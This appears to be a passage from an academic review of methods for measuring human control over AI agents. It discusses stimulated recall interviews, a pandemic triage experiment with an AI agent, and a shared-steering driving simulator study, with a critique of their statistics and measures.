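Suppose two coders each mark 80 of 100 answers as "felt able to intervene", and they agree on 84 answers. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, well below the raw agreement of 84%. According to Stodter and Whitehead, coders who fully understand the task can reach reliability scores of up to .8 or .9. Even scores that high don't show that the answers are true, because coders can agree on the meaning of an answer that the person made up.

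### A sample interview about one decision

Suppose an AI agent and a human dispatcher run an ambulance control room together. The agent announces that it will move ambulance 7 from the south of the city to the north, and does so 20 seconds later because the dispatcher doesn't cancel the move. Ten minutes after that, someone in the south has a heart attack and waits longer for help than if ambulance 7 had stayed.

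A researcher could interview the dispatcher at the end of the shift with these questions:

| Stage or topic | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Before the replay | What do you remember about ambulance 7 going north? |
| After a replay that stops as the ambulance sets off | What was going on here? |
| Time | How much time did you have to think about the move? |
| Information | What did you look at? Was there anything you wanted to know but couldn't find out? |
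| Understanding | What did you think the agent's reason was? |
| Ability to intervene | What, if anything, did you think you could do about the move? |
| Felt control | How far did it feel up to you whether the ambulance moved? |
| Contentment at the time | How did you feel about the decision then? |
| Contentment now | How do you feel about it now? |

Van den Bosch and colleagues give example questions about time, information, skills and contentment, but none about whether the leader could have changed the decision or felt in control of it. A researcher who used only these questions would have to infer felt control from the answers, although people can have plenty of time and information and still feel that a decision wasn't theirs.

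Imagine that two dispatchers have handled the same event in separate sessions. The first answers, "I saw the countdown start. There were two other crews free in the south, so I was happy to let it go. I kept the cursor on the cancel button while I checked." The second answers, "It would have popped up, they always do. I'd have stopped it if it was wrong. It was a sensible move." On a questionnaire, both might have given their control a 6 out of 7. Coders should treat their answers differently:

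| Topic | First dispatcher | Second dispatcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of the answer | Memory of this event | Inference from what usually happens |
| Time | Enough to check | No evidence |
| Information | Knew how many crews were free | No evidence |
| Understanding | No evidence yet | No evidence yet |
| Ability to intervene | Felt able to cancel at the time | Believes in general that cancelling is possible |
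| Felt control | Probably high | Unknown |
| Contentment | Content at the time | Content now |

The second answer has some value because it shows that the dispatcher believes they control the system, but it doesn't show what they felt, if anything, when ambulance 7 moved. The interviewer would then ask the specific questions, and if the answers were no more informative, the coders would have to accept "unknown".

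Ericsson and Simon explain why detail makes an answer more credible. Someone who says they solved a problem by breaking it into subgoals may only be saying what sounds plausible. If they immediately describe a particular subgoal that fits the problem and the other evidence, the answer is harder to explain unless they remember it. For the same reason, "I checked the south and there were two crews free" is better evidence of memory than "I always keep an eye on it".

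### How it compares with other methods

Rating scales are quicker than interviews, and everyone answers the same question. Researchers can collect ratings during a task, as Carstensen and colleagues did after every ten-second round of their computer game, which leaves people little time to forget. But a low rating doesn't show whether the person lacked time, lacked information or thought the cancel button was broken, and an organisation would need a different fix for each. A sensible compromise is to collect quick ratings during the task and then replay the moments with the lowest and highest ratings in an interview.

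Thinking aloud doesn't rely on memory, because people say what they are thinking while they work. It suits a golfer better than a coach or a dispatcher, who need to talk to other people during the task. Ericsson and Simon also note that people tend to say less or fall silent when a task becomes very demanding. A researcher studying control would then have little or no record of the moments when an operator was struggling to keep up with the machine.

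Thinking aloud during a task can also change how well people do it. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students anagrams, choices between gambles, picture puzzles and mental arithmetic. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers. It did not significantly change accuracy on the anagrams or picture puzzles.

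The critical decision method is closer to stimulated recall. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s, drawing on interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer asks the person to describe one demanding incident, then goes through it with them several times, first to establish the sequence of events and then to find out what they noticed, which options they considered and what they might have done if something had been different. The method doesn't require a recording, so it works for rare emergencies, but it relies more on memory. The answers to its "what if" questions can show whether a dispatcher believes cancelling the move would have worked, but not whether it would have.

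Researchers can also replay an event from the person's own viewpoint. Stodter and Whitehead mention a study of teaching that based its interviews on recordings from eye-tracking glasses with a camera. Footage from a camera in the corner of a room shows people things they couldn't see at the time, including themselves, so they may comment as spectators. A recording of their own view avoids this problem, but it still can't show how they interpreted what they saw.

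Russo and colleagues tested a method similar to stimulated recall. Immediately after solving a problem in silence, students described what they had been thinking, prompted by their own answer, the original problem, or the problem with a replay of their eye movements over it. The study reported substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks. Stimulated recall interviews with operators may be at least as prone to these errors, since few could take place so soon after each decision.

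But the test had weaknesses. Students watching the eye-movement replay were asked to explain *why* they had looked where they did, an instruction the researchers themselves call improper because it invites theorising. The researchers also had to use thinking aloud as the standard for accurate recall, even though it had changed how well students did in two of the tasks. The results show that an immediate replay doesn't guarantee accurate recall, but they don't measure how inaccurate recall would be in a well-run interview.

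### Can people report what they experienced?

Ericsson and Simon argue that people can report what they paid attention to, as long as it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it from long-term memory. If they never paid attention to something, they have no memory of it and can only guess when asked about it.

How researchers ask can greatly affect what people retrieve. In several experiments, people learned a list of word pairs faster when earlier lists had given them a link between the two words. When researchers questioned them informally at the end, they found no sign that people knew they had used the links. In 1966, Dean and Martin instead showed people each item again and asked what had come to mind when they saw it. Most reported using at least one link. This supports the idea behind stimulated recall, which also uses a specific cue and asks about a specific moment.

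Dean and Martin also found that people who had practised the list for ten extra rounds reported fewer links, presumably because the right answer came automatically. This is a problem for interviews with experienced operators. The recruiter from the hiring example, who has clicked "approve" every Monday for a year, may not remember any particular click. The immediate feeling of agency presents a similar problem because it mostly stays in the background. People may have paid it so little attention that an interview can recover only their judgements about control and the occasional moment when the feeling broke down.

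#### Do people know why they did something?

Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against trusting such reports. In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

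People also blamed things that had made no difference. In another study, students watched a film while someone ran a power saw in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. A dispatcher might therefore blame time pressure for not cancelling a move because it sounds like a good reason.

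The critique casts less doubt on answers to a question such as "What did you see?" than on answers to "Why did you let it go?". Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and that they know more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. Ericsson and Simon reply that, under their own theory, these are exactly the things people can report. They also complain that Nisbett and Wilson rely on words like "often" and "sometimes" without working out when reports fail.

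Another reply applies to experienced control in particular. A shopper who sincerely believes that she chose the stockings for their quality is wrong about the cause but right about what she believes. Likewise, a dispatcher who wrongly thinks they decided where the ambulance went is accurately reporting experienced control. The mistake matters for measuring actual control, whereas a belief that the dispatcher formed only when the interviewer asked would spoil a measure of experienced control.

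Nisbett and Wilson suggest looking for such invented answers by comparing people's reports with outsiders' guesses. In an unpublished study by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a file about a woman and reported how various facts in it had influenced their opinion of her. Other people, who hadn't read the file, predicted each fact's influence from a short description. The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between .77 and .99 depending on the type of judgement. But participants' reports of how the facts had affected their liking for her correlated at −.31 with the facts' actual effects.

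For the ambulance case, a researcher could show the clip to dispatchers who weren't on duty and ask how much control their colleague probably felt. If their guesses matched the colleague's answers, the interview might have collected only what any dispatcher would say. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the original review was selective, that participants may have picked up on what the experimenters expected, and that agreement between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test. The last objection seems right, since a dispatcher could remember the event perfectly and a colleague could still guess correctly. The comparison is most useful when the answers differ from the guesses and fit the other evidence about what happened.

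#### Choice blindness and hindsight

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. This effect, known as choice blindness, suggests that an operator might defend an AI agent's decision as their own.

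A replay helps because it shows people what they chose, provided the recording is complete and the interviewer doesn't misdescribe it. But people can still make up reasons, even for a choice they did make. The interviewer can reduce this risk by asking whose decision it was before asking for reasons, and by not calling it "your decision" in the meantime.

Hindsight is harder to remove. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. A dispatcher who knows about the heart attack may remember having doubts about moving ambulance 7. They may also remember having less control, because people in Oishi and colleagues' steering task reported less control over the dot after a failure. Stopping the replay before the outcome helps a little. Holding the interview before the dispatcher learns the outcome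 would help more, but this is rarely possible outside a simulation.

#### Lyle's cautions and the effect of the interview itself

Stodter and Whitehead, drawing partly on Lyle's paper, say that the results of stimulated recall depend on people's memory, their ability to report their reasoning, and their honesty. Lyle did not present the method as a direct record of people's thoughts. Watching oneself can also be uncomfortable, and one coach said that "there's nowhere to hide". A dispatcher whose employer runs the interview has an obvious reason to say that there was no time to intervene. Practice interviews, independent interviewers and confidentiality can make it easier to answer honestly, but they can't correct for poor memory.

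The interview can also change how people behave. Stodter and Whitehead note that replaying video can work as guided reflection and prompt coaches to change what they do. This is welcome in training, but it can distort a comparison of several systems, because a dispatcher who has just discussed a missed chance to cancel may watch the agent more closely in the next session. Researchers could hold all the interviews at the end, though participants would forget more by then, or interview only some participants and check whether they behave differently from the rest.

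Stodter and Whitehead doubt that the method is suited to uncovering what people really thought at the time. They would rather use it to help coaches and researchers make sense of events together, but that would not measure how much control people felt during the task. It would be better to test the method by varying how much control people have, collecting quick ratings from some of them during the task, and checking whether the coded interviews show the same rises and falls. Russo and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers should check the validity of verbal reports by experiment rather than rely on theory to guarantee it.

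### What log data must be added

Suppose the interview works perfectly, and the first dispatcher accurately recalls seeing the countdown, checking the other crews and feeling able to cancel the move. Suppose also that a software fault had disconnected the cancel button two minutes earlier. The dispatcher would have had the same experience and given the same answers, but the ambulance would have gone north whatever they did. No improvement to the interview could reveal this, because the dispatcher never experienced the fault.

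A researcher therefore needs separate evidence for each topic in the interview:

| Topic | What to compare the answer with |
| --- | --- |
| Time | The interval between the agent's notice and its action, and what else the dispatcher had to handle during it |
| Information | What the screen showed and what the dispatcher opened |
| Understanding | The facts that actually changed the agent's decision, and whether the dispatcher can predict its decisions in new cases |
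| Ability to intervene | Whether the system would have accepted and carried out a cancellation |
| Felt control | How much the dispatcher's choice changed the probability that the ambulance would move |

Contentment has no counterpart in the table. The researcher could compare it with guidelines or patients' outcomes, but that would show whether the decision was good, not who controlled it.

An ordinary log would record that the dispatcher didn't cancel the move, which describes exercised control, but it wouldn't show what would have happened if they had. To measure available control, the researcher could restore the system to its state at that moment in a simulator, cancel the move and see whether the ambulance stays. If the system behaves partly at random, this would take many runs with and without the cancellation. The coders should finish coding the interview answers before they see the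 simulation results, so that the results don't influence their interpretation.

The log also has to include any instructions the dispatcher gave at the start of the shift, such as an order to keep at least two crews in the south, because these instructions are exercised control too.

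## What did an experiment on pandemic triage find?

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested their measures of control on a task in which an AI agent helped a person decide which patients got a hospital bed. They ran the experiment in the Netherlands in February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19. Many people there feared "code black", a shortage so severe that hospitals could no longer treat every patient as usual, and the government had prepared a protocol for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds. Code black never happened, but the researchers expected the heated debate about it to make participants take the task seriously.

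The experiment was mainly meant to test whether the measures worked, and secondarily to compare ways of organising the team. Doing both at once is hard because, if a measure shows no difference between two teams, either the measure is too crude or the teams really did feel the same to their members.

### Sixteen patients and nine beds

The 21 participants were aged 19 to 47, with an average age of 27. All had higher education and an affinity for technology, and none worked or studied in medicine. Each played a hospital doctor during code black.

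In every round, 16 fictitious patients arrived at irregular intervals. The participant sent each one to intensive care (three beds), to a ward (six beds) or home. Patients could get worse while they waited, and a seriously ill patient could die before the participant decided. A card showed each patient's photo, symptoms, fitness, age, gender, marital status, profession and a short life story. Participants knew that between 12 and 20 patients would come, but not the exact number.

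Participants were told to follow a simplified version of the Dutch guidelines as closely as possible, and to use their own judgement where the guidelines gave no answer. Everyone did the first round alone. They then did three more rounds with an agent, each with a different team design, in random order.

| Round | What the agent did | What the person could do during the round |
| --- | --- | --- |
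| Solo (always first) | Nothing | Decide on every patient |
| Advice | Showed statistics on earlier patients and recommended a decision | Decide on every patient |
| Divided patients | Decided on some of the patients | Decide on the others, and take over some of the agent's |
| Agent alone | Decided on every patient | Watch |

When the person and the agent divided the patients, the agent scored each of its own and handed the person any whose scores were within half a point of each other. It also alerted the person when it had run out of the right kind of bed for a patient, so that the person could take over.

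In the agent-alone round, participants had only prior control, meaning control through instructions given in advance. They gave these instructions by answering a short questionnaire after the solo round. It asked whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count when intensive care beds are scarce and, if so, who should get priority.

The agent used the answers to calculate each patient's score. Mild symptoms counted for 1 point, moderate symptoms for 2 and severe symptoms for 3. Fitness and the four social factors could together add or subtract up to 1 point. A patient with 3 points or more went to intensive care, a patient with at least 2 went to the ward, and anyone else went home. If the right kind of bed wasn't free, the patient got the next best care.

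These answers could decide who got a bed. Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of an unmarried 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness. If the participant favours older patients, women, married people and care workers, the librarian scores 1.2 and goes home. If the participant has the opposite preferences, the librarian scores 2.6 under the same formula and gets a ward bed. A married 62-year-old female nurse with the same symptoms and fitness would get a ward bed in the first case and go home in the second.

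Participants therefore had some actual control over the agent's decisions, but only through these four factors. For example, they could not tell it to keep an intensive care bed free for a sicker patient who might arrive later.

### The measures of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues divide meaningful human control into three components. Subjective control is their term for experienced control. Normative control is the leader's power to make the team follow guidelines from an outside authority. Moral control is the power to make the team act on the leader's own moral values, which matters most when the guidelines give no clear answer.

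They measured subjective control in two ways. After each round, participants rated on a five-point scale how far these statements applied to them:

- It was difficult to keep an overview of the patients and resources.
- They felt time pressure when making their choices.
- For most patients, they made a decision that was appropriate at the time, with a good distribution of care.
- Their decisions led to a good distribution of care among all patients.

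None of these statements mentions the agent or is about control. The first two are about working conditions, and the others are about the quality of the decisions. A participant who only watched the agent work could get a perfect score if they kept track of the patients, felt no hurry and liked the result. Someone who felt rushed could get a low score even if they made every decision alone.

Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They point out that someone might approve of how the team distributed care while feeling little control over the agent, or might not count the agent's decisions as "my decisions". In the agent-alone round, participants made no triage decisions, so the last two statements, taken literally, referred to nothing.

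The second measure was a very simplified form of stimulated recall. Participants saw the decisions about four randomly chosen patients and rated how content they were with each. The researchers didn't ask any of the questions about time, information or skills that they recommend for the method, and contentment alone is weak evidence of how much control participants felt. The experiment also didn't measure locus of control or trust, so it can't support the claim that one influences the other.

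To measure normative control, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged whether each possible decision for each of the 64 patient cards would comply with the guidelines. A team's score was the proportion of its 16 decisions that complied.

To measure moral control, the researchers compared the decisions with each participant's questionnaire answers. If a participant favoured married people, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, sending them to the ward scored 0 and sending them home scored −1.

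Participants also rated how likeable, difficult and believable the task was, and how much "moral load" (the effort of considering and applying moral principles) they felt. The researchers relied on some of these ratings in their conclusions, though they did not present them as measures of subjective control.

### What participants reported

To compare the rounds, Van den Bosch and colleagues used the Friedman test, which ranks each person's ratings from lowest to highest and checks whether the ranks follow a consistent pattern across people. The size of the pattern can be expressed as Kendall's W:

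W = χ² / (N × (k − 1))

N is the number of people and k is the number of rounds. W ranges from 0, when people's rankings show no agreement, to 1, when everyone ranks the rounds in the same order.

| Rating | People | Rounds | χ² | p | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-assessed control | 19 | 4 | 6.17 | about .10 | .11 |
| Contentment with decisions | 21 | 4 | 3.74 | about .29 | .06 |
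| Moral load | 19 | 4 | 9.44 | about .02 | .17 |
| Believability of the task | 21 | 3 | 9.46 | about .009 | .23 |
| Liking of the task | 21 | 3 | 10.3 | about .006 | .25 |

The p values in the table are calculated from the chi-square values. Van den Bosch and colleagues report p < .001 for believability and liking, but their chi-square values give larger p values, which are still significant.

Neither measure of subjective control differed significantly between rounds. Contentment averaged 3.1, which the researchers take to suggest that participants felt in control of the team's decisions. If that scale also ran from 1 to 5, the average was only 0.1 above the midpoint.

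The paper's abstract gives a different impression, stating that participants felt more engaged and "were able to exercise more control" when the agent advised them or shared the patients with them. They could do more in those rounds only because the researchers had designed the rounds that way. The paper doesn't report how often participants rejected the agent's advice or took over a patient from it, so we don't know how much control they exercised.

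Van den Bosch and colleagues also conclude that their measures of subjective control can detect differences between team designs. They cite as evidence that participants found the agent-alone design less believable, less engaging and less morally demanding. But a participant might doubt that any hospital would let software decide alone, or get bored watching it, regardless of how much control they felt.

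Moral load is more relevant because one of its four statements is about whether participants felt responsible for the patients' well-being. The other three are about choices they made, such as whether they felt uncomfortable with some of them. In the agent-alone round, participants made no such choices, so low ratings may only mean that they answered accurately.

The researchers add that people are more likely to be discontented with decisions in the agent-alone design. Contentment was lowest in that round, but differences this large between rounds would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

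### Why the result doesn't show equal feelings

Van den Bosch and colleagues make a common mistake when they interpret the non-significant result for self-assessed control as showing that team design did not affect how much control participants experienced. A conventional p value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never evidence for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* points out that a real effect can produce a non-significant result if there are too few subjects or the data vary too much.

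Nineteen people are few for detecting a difference in felt control between designs. Suppose that working with the agent-alone design instead of the advice design lowers felt control by 0.4 points on average, and that the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A t-test comparing the two rounds would detect the difference only slightly more than half the time. The Friedman test works differently, but the small sample limits it too.

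To show that two designs feel alike, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). If that difference is 0.3 points and individual changes again have a standard deviation of 0.8, a study of 19 people could not pass the test even if both designs got the same average rating, because the margin of error would be about 0.32 points either way. The study would need about 60 people to have an 80% chance of passing, assuming that the designs really do feel alike.

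*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends treating a result as inconclusive when the confidence interval still includes differences of practical importance. The result for self-assessed control fits this description. Its W of .11 is not far below the .17 for moral load, so there is little evidence that team design changed moral load but not felt control.

A larger sample would not have solved the problem with the questionnaire. The agent-alone design might have made people feel less in control while putting them under less time pressure. The loss of control might not show up in their ratings, and the lower time pressure would raise their score. With a thousand participants, the researchers could have established precisely that the designs got similar scores and still not have known whether people felt equally in control of the agent.

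### Guideline compliance and survival

The rounds differed much more clearly in compliance with the guidelines, which was lowest in the solo round and highest when person and agent divided the patients. Every pair of rounds differed significantly except the solo and agent-alone rounds. Overall, 54% of decisions complied. In the simulation's model of patients' health, more patients also survived when the agent gave advice or shared the work than in the other two rounds.

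Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that people who directly control a team make decisions that follow the guidelines more closely and lead to better outcomes. But each team design had its own set of 16 patients, the same for every participant. The researchers made the four sets similar, but even small differences could matter. One set might have contained more patients for whom the nurse accepted two of the three decisions, which would raise compliance whoever was deciding. The researchers could have prevented this by rotating the sets between designs. The solo round also always came first, when participants had practised using the screen but had not done triage.

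The measure can also penalise good planning. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. If six patients in a set were so ill that the nurse considered only intensive care compliant, the three available beds would limit the team to 13 compliant decisions out of 16, or 81%. A participant who sent a very ill but fit patient to the ward to save a bed for someone in greater danger would lose a point, even though participants were instructed to do what was best for the whole group. Van den Bosch and colleagues write that many participants developed strategies like this, but concede that the experiment can't determine whether people used them or whether they worked.

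#### Who was responsible for the compliance?

Even with a perfect measure of compliance, we would need to know how much of the compliance came from the person. In the agent-alone round, the person did nothing after answering the questionnaire, so the score mostly reflected the agent's formula. When the person and the agent divided the patients, the score combined decisions by both.

That round does give the experiment's best evidence that people contributed something. The agent used the same formula as in the agent-alone round, but the team followed the guidelines more often than the agent had alone. If the two sets of patients were equally difficult, the people must have improved on the agent's decisions, at least for the patients they handled.

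The researchers could test this without recruiting anyone else. The agent follows fixed rules, so they could run it alone on the patients from the divided round and compare its compliance with the team's. The difference would estimate what the person added, and it wouldn't depend on whether different sets of patients were equally difficult.

Compliance in the advice round is harder to interpret, because someone can follow good advice without exercising any judgement. In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (2023), Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues had people do pandemic triage with an agent that gave either sound or biased advice. The study was exploratory, but its results suggested that participants may not have had enough control to correct the agent's bias. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis on the same question, concludes more firmly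 that participants were not resilient to the bias. The thesis and the article may describe the same data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

If people follow biased advice about as readily as sound advice, high compliance in the advice round may reflect the advice more than the person's control. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure of normative control, but later suggest that systematic and sustained compliance generally demonstrates it. Sustained compliance makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the person or the agent was responsible.

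### Why the measure of moral control failed

Scores for moral control were close to zero in every round: −0.02 when participants worked alone, 0.12 with advice, −0.22 when patients were divided between participant and agent, and −0.14 with the agent alone. The overall average did not differ significantly from zero, nor did the rounds differ significantly from each other. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this to the questionnaire about values. They think a few abstract questions don't make people reflect deeply or feel the emotions that moral decisions involve, and that dialogue or more immersive situations would work better.

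The agent-alone round suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. The agent's formula included the participant's questionnaire answers, and the researchers then used the same answers to score the agent's decisions. Even if those answers were shallow, decisions based partly on them should have scored above zero on average, but they scored slightly below zero.

A more likely explanation is that the scoring ignored how ill the patients were. In the researchers' example, a participant who favours married people loses a point whenever a married patient goes home, even if that patient has mild symptoms and doesn't need a bed. Both the guidelines and the agent's formula gave symptoms far more weight than marital status, so the scores mostly reflect which patients were seriously ill. Participants also had instructions to put the guidelines before their own values, so those values could affect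 few decisions.

A fairer test would ask participants to give the last bed to one of two patients who are equally ill and equally fit but differ in one social factor. The choice would reveal a preference, and researchers could check whether the agent makes the same choice.

### What health professionals said about the same designs

Three months before the triage experiment, most of the same researchers had tried an earlier version of the task on seven health professionals. Four had experience as triage volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) report in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that the professionals took part individually in sessions of about two hours. They thought aloud during the rounds and answered open questions afterwards. One of them missed the round with divided patients because of a technical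 problem.

These interviews showed clear differences between the designs. Five of the seven participants ranked the advice design first, mainly because they felt they had complete control over the decisions. When the patients were divided between them and the agent, most struggled to keep an overview, because the agent's decisions used up beds they might need for their own patients. They still felt some control, and all valued being able to overrule how the agent divided the patients. Six ranked the agent-alone design last because they couldn't directly influence the decisions, and one said, "I do not feel part of a team".

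The professionals' feeling of control in the advice round may have been partly mistaken. When the agent's advice differed from their first opinion, many took this as a sign to change their decision. They assumed the advice represented what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". But the researchers had built the advice from the choices of ten non-experts, who had assigned care to the same patients as if there were no shortage of beds. The professionals made the final decision about every patient, but some apparently let laypeople's choices override their own judgement. Van der Waa and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

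In the agent-alone round, they may have made the opposite mistake and underestimated their control. None of them felt that answering the values questionnaire gave them control, even when they could see that the agent was acting on their answers. Yet in this version of the formula, two answers in favour of a patient with moderate symptoms, and none against, were enough to move that patient from the ward to intensive care.

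Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that how much control people feel depends on how quickly they see the effects of their instructions. The professionals answered the questionnaire before the agent triaged any patients, and they never saw what it would have done if they had answered differently. As one remedy, the researchers propose that the agent show people the likely consequences of their instructions, for instance by simulating its own behaviour. If the simulation is accurate, this could also make people's sense of control more accurate.

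These results are tentative because there were only seven participants. The professionals also did the rounds in a fixed order, with the agent-alone design last, so they may have been tired by then or may have disliked losing options they had just had. Still, the contrast with the later experiment deserves attention. When interviewers asked the professionals directly about control, their answers differed a great deal between designs, whereas responses to the later experiment's four statements about overview, time pressure and the distribution of care did not differ significantly. The simplest explanation is that the statements measured the wrong thing, although health professionals may also care more than other people about who makes medical decisions.

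The statements came from the interview study. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote eight statements about control, used them only to start a conversation, and stressed that they were not a validated measure. Van den Bosch and colleagues kept all eight with small changes in wording, but used four to measure subjective control and the other four to measure moral load. The statements' shared origin may be why they treat the effect on moral load as evidence about subjective control. Whether their experiment found an effect on subjective control therefore depends on which of the eight statements one counts as measuring it.

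Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest, based on both studies, that prior control contributes little to meaningful human control. But they tested a very limited form of it, in which participants could instruct the agent only about four social factors and answered the questionnaire once. The agent-alone design was originally meant to let people watch the agent, work out where it went wrong and then revise their instructions, but neither study let them do so. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while still being able to make last-minute changes, which the agent-alone design didn't allow.

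### Re-enacting decisions instead of rating them

Van den Bosch and colleagues came to doubt that rating scales were the right tool. Participants give ratings after the round, when they may struggle to recall how a decision felt. Asking during the task would avoid this, but the researchers worry that it would interfere with the task. They propose reconstructing the situation afterwards, having the participant make the triage decision again, and then holding an open interview with guiding questions.

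This goes further than stimulated recall, in which people only see a record of what happened. Facing one remaining bed and two very ill patients again might remind a participant of details that a list of past decisions wouldn't, such as having overlooked the agent's warning. An open interview would also let the researcher ask whether the participant had felt able to overrule the agent, which none of the ratings covered.

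Re-enacting a decision may create a new experience that people confuse with the original one. By then they have finished the round, and they may know that no more patients are coming or that one of the two patients died. Someone who felt rushed the first time may feel calm and in charge the second time, and report that instead. Researchers could reduce the problem by restoring the original time limit and hiding everything that happened later. They could also compare the two decisions, since a different choice would suggest that the re-enactment had not recreated the original situation.

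In the agent-alone design, the participant makes no triage decisions that could be re-enacted. The researcher could instead replay the round, let the participant decide about the same patients, and compare those decisions with the agent's. Close agreement would show that the agent had done what the participant wanted, which is relevant to moral control. The researcher would still have to ask the participant how much control they had felt while watching the agent.

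## Do people's reports of control match their behaviour in cars, robot teams and AI agents?

People's reports of control can match their behaviour across systems, if people report more control over the system they control more, or across occasions, if the same person reports more control at the times when they had more. A study can find one kind of match without the other. The triage experiment could test neither, because it didn't ask participants to rate their control over the agent. Other researchers have compared ratings with logs of what people did in simulations of a car, a burning building and a kitchen.

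### Sharing a steering wheel with the car

Many new cars can steer and keep their speed, but the driver has to supervise them and is responsible if something goes wrong. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. Each run lasted less than two minutes, and the car travelled along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h. The driver had no pedals and had to overtake slower traffic by steering into the oncoming lane.

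With shared steering, the software turned the wheel at the same time as the driver, who could feel it pushing and push back. With traded steering, a light push on the wheel switched the software off, and it gradually took over again once the driver had eased off for a second. Each driver made one run without help and then four with each kind of steering, in random order.

In each of the eight automated runs, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers knew that the software might cause a collision and that they had to step in, but they didn't know when this would happen. After each run, they rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed with seven statements, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle".

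Drivers reported more control with shared steering. They also felt safer and reported understanding the car better, working with it more closely and trusting it more. George and colleagues hadn't predicted these differences, so they treat them as exploratory. Ratings of responsibility were relatively high with both kinds of steering and did not differ significantly.

The table compares these ratings of control with what the simulator recorded. The links in the last column come from a statistical model that adjusts for the kind of steering and the other behaviours. Links marked with an asterisk are exploratory.

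| Behaviour | Shared steering compared with traded | Link with felt control across runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | Slower reactions, more felt control (.24) |
| Time to collision at the closest point | Longer | None found |
| Strongest push on the wheel | Weaker | None found |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | None found |
| Conflict between driver's and software's pushes | No difference found | More conflict, more felt control, with shared steering only (.39)* |
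| Deviation from the software's path | No difference found | More deviation, less felt control (−.19)* |

The middle column suggests that reports and behaviour matched across systems. With shared steering, drivers reacted sooner, stayed further from a collision and felt more in control. But the paper doesn't report how many crashes there were, so it isn't clear how often drivers had enough control to prevent one.

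Some of the differences in behaviour also depend on how events were defined. George and colleagues counted a takeover with shared steering whenever the driver and the software began to push against each other, and with traded steering when the driver's push switched the software off. Five quick nudges might therefore count as five takeovers with shared steering and one with traded steering. They also used different signals to detect a reaction. Time to collision is a fairer comparison because they calculated it the same way throughout.

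Drivers felt more in control with shared steering, although it arguably gave them less authority than traded steering. With traded steering, a light push gave the driver sole control of the wheel, whereas with shared steering the software always influenced the steering too. The drivers may still have been right, because authority is of little use to someone who notices the motorcyclist too late. Four drivers also mentioned the effort of readapting after an abrupt takeover.

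#### Why did slower drivers feel more in control?

Among runs with the same kind of steering, slower reactions went with more felt control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. Complacency could explain this, since drivers who feel in control may relax and react late. George and colleagues doubt this because shared steering produced both more felt control and faster reactions. But their model already adjusts for the kind of steering, so a difference between the two kinds doesn't rule out complacency within each.

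They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which might make drivers more aware of their own influence. The result could also be due to chance, since they tested 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour, and this one (p = .014) would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

The link between conflict and feeling understood would survive it. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt the car had understood their intentions (coefficient −.34, p = .001). The data confirmed only this one of the 15 predictions.

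The software had no information about drivers' intentions. It followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver, so drivers could feel understood only when the path happened to suit them. Feeling understood is also different from feeling in control. With shared steering, drivers seemed to feel more in control on runs with more conflict. A driver who resists the software's steering and prevails could reasonably report feeling both misunderstood and in control.

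The study's closest measure of how much control drivers exercised is the car's deviation from the recorded path, because the car would have stayed on that path without the driver. Yet drivers felt less in control on runs with more deviation. Some of the deviation was probably unintended, since drivers also complained of overshooting. Because the measure combines deliberate steering with mistakes, it is unlikely to match felt control closely.

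#### Feeling responsible

George and colleagues found no link between how often drivers took over and how responsible they felt. Drivers had been told beforehand that they must intervene, and one said they knew they were responsible even when they weren't actively controlling the car. Others felt more responsible when overtaking and less on monotonous stretches of road.

In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) proposes that people will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. The drivers' comments partly fit this. But the software failed on every automated run, so the experiment can't show how responsible people feel after months without a failure.

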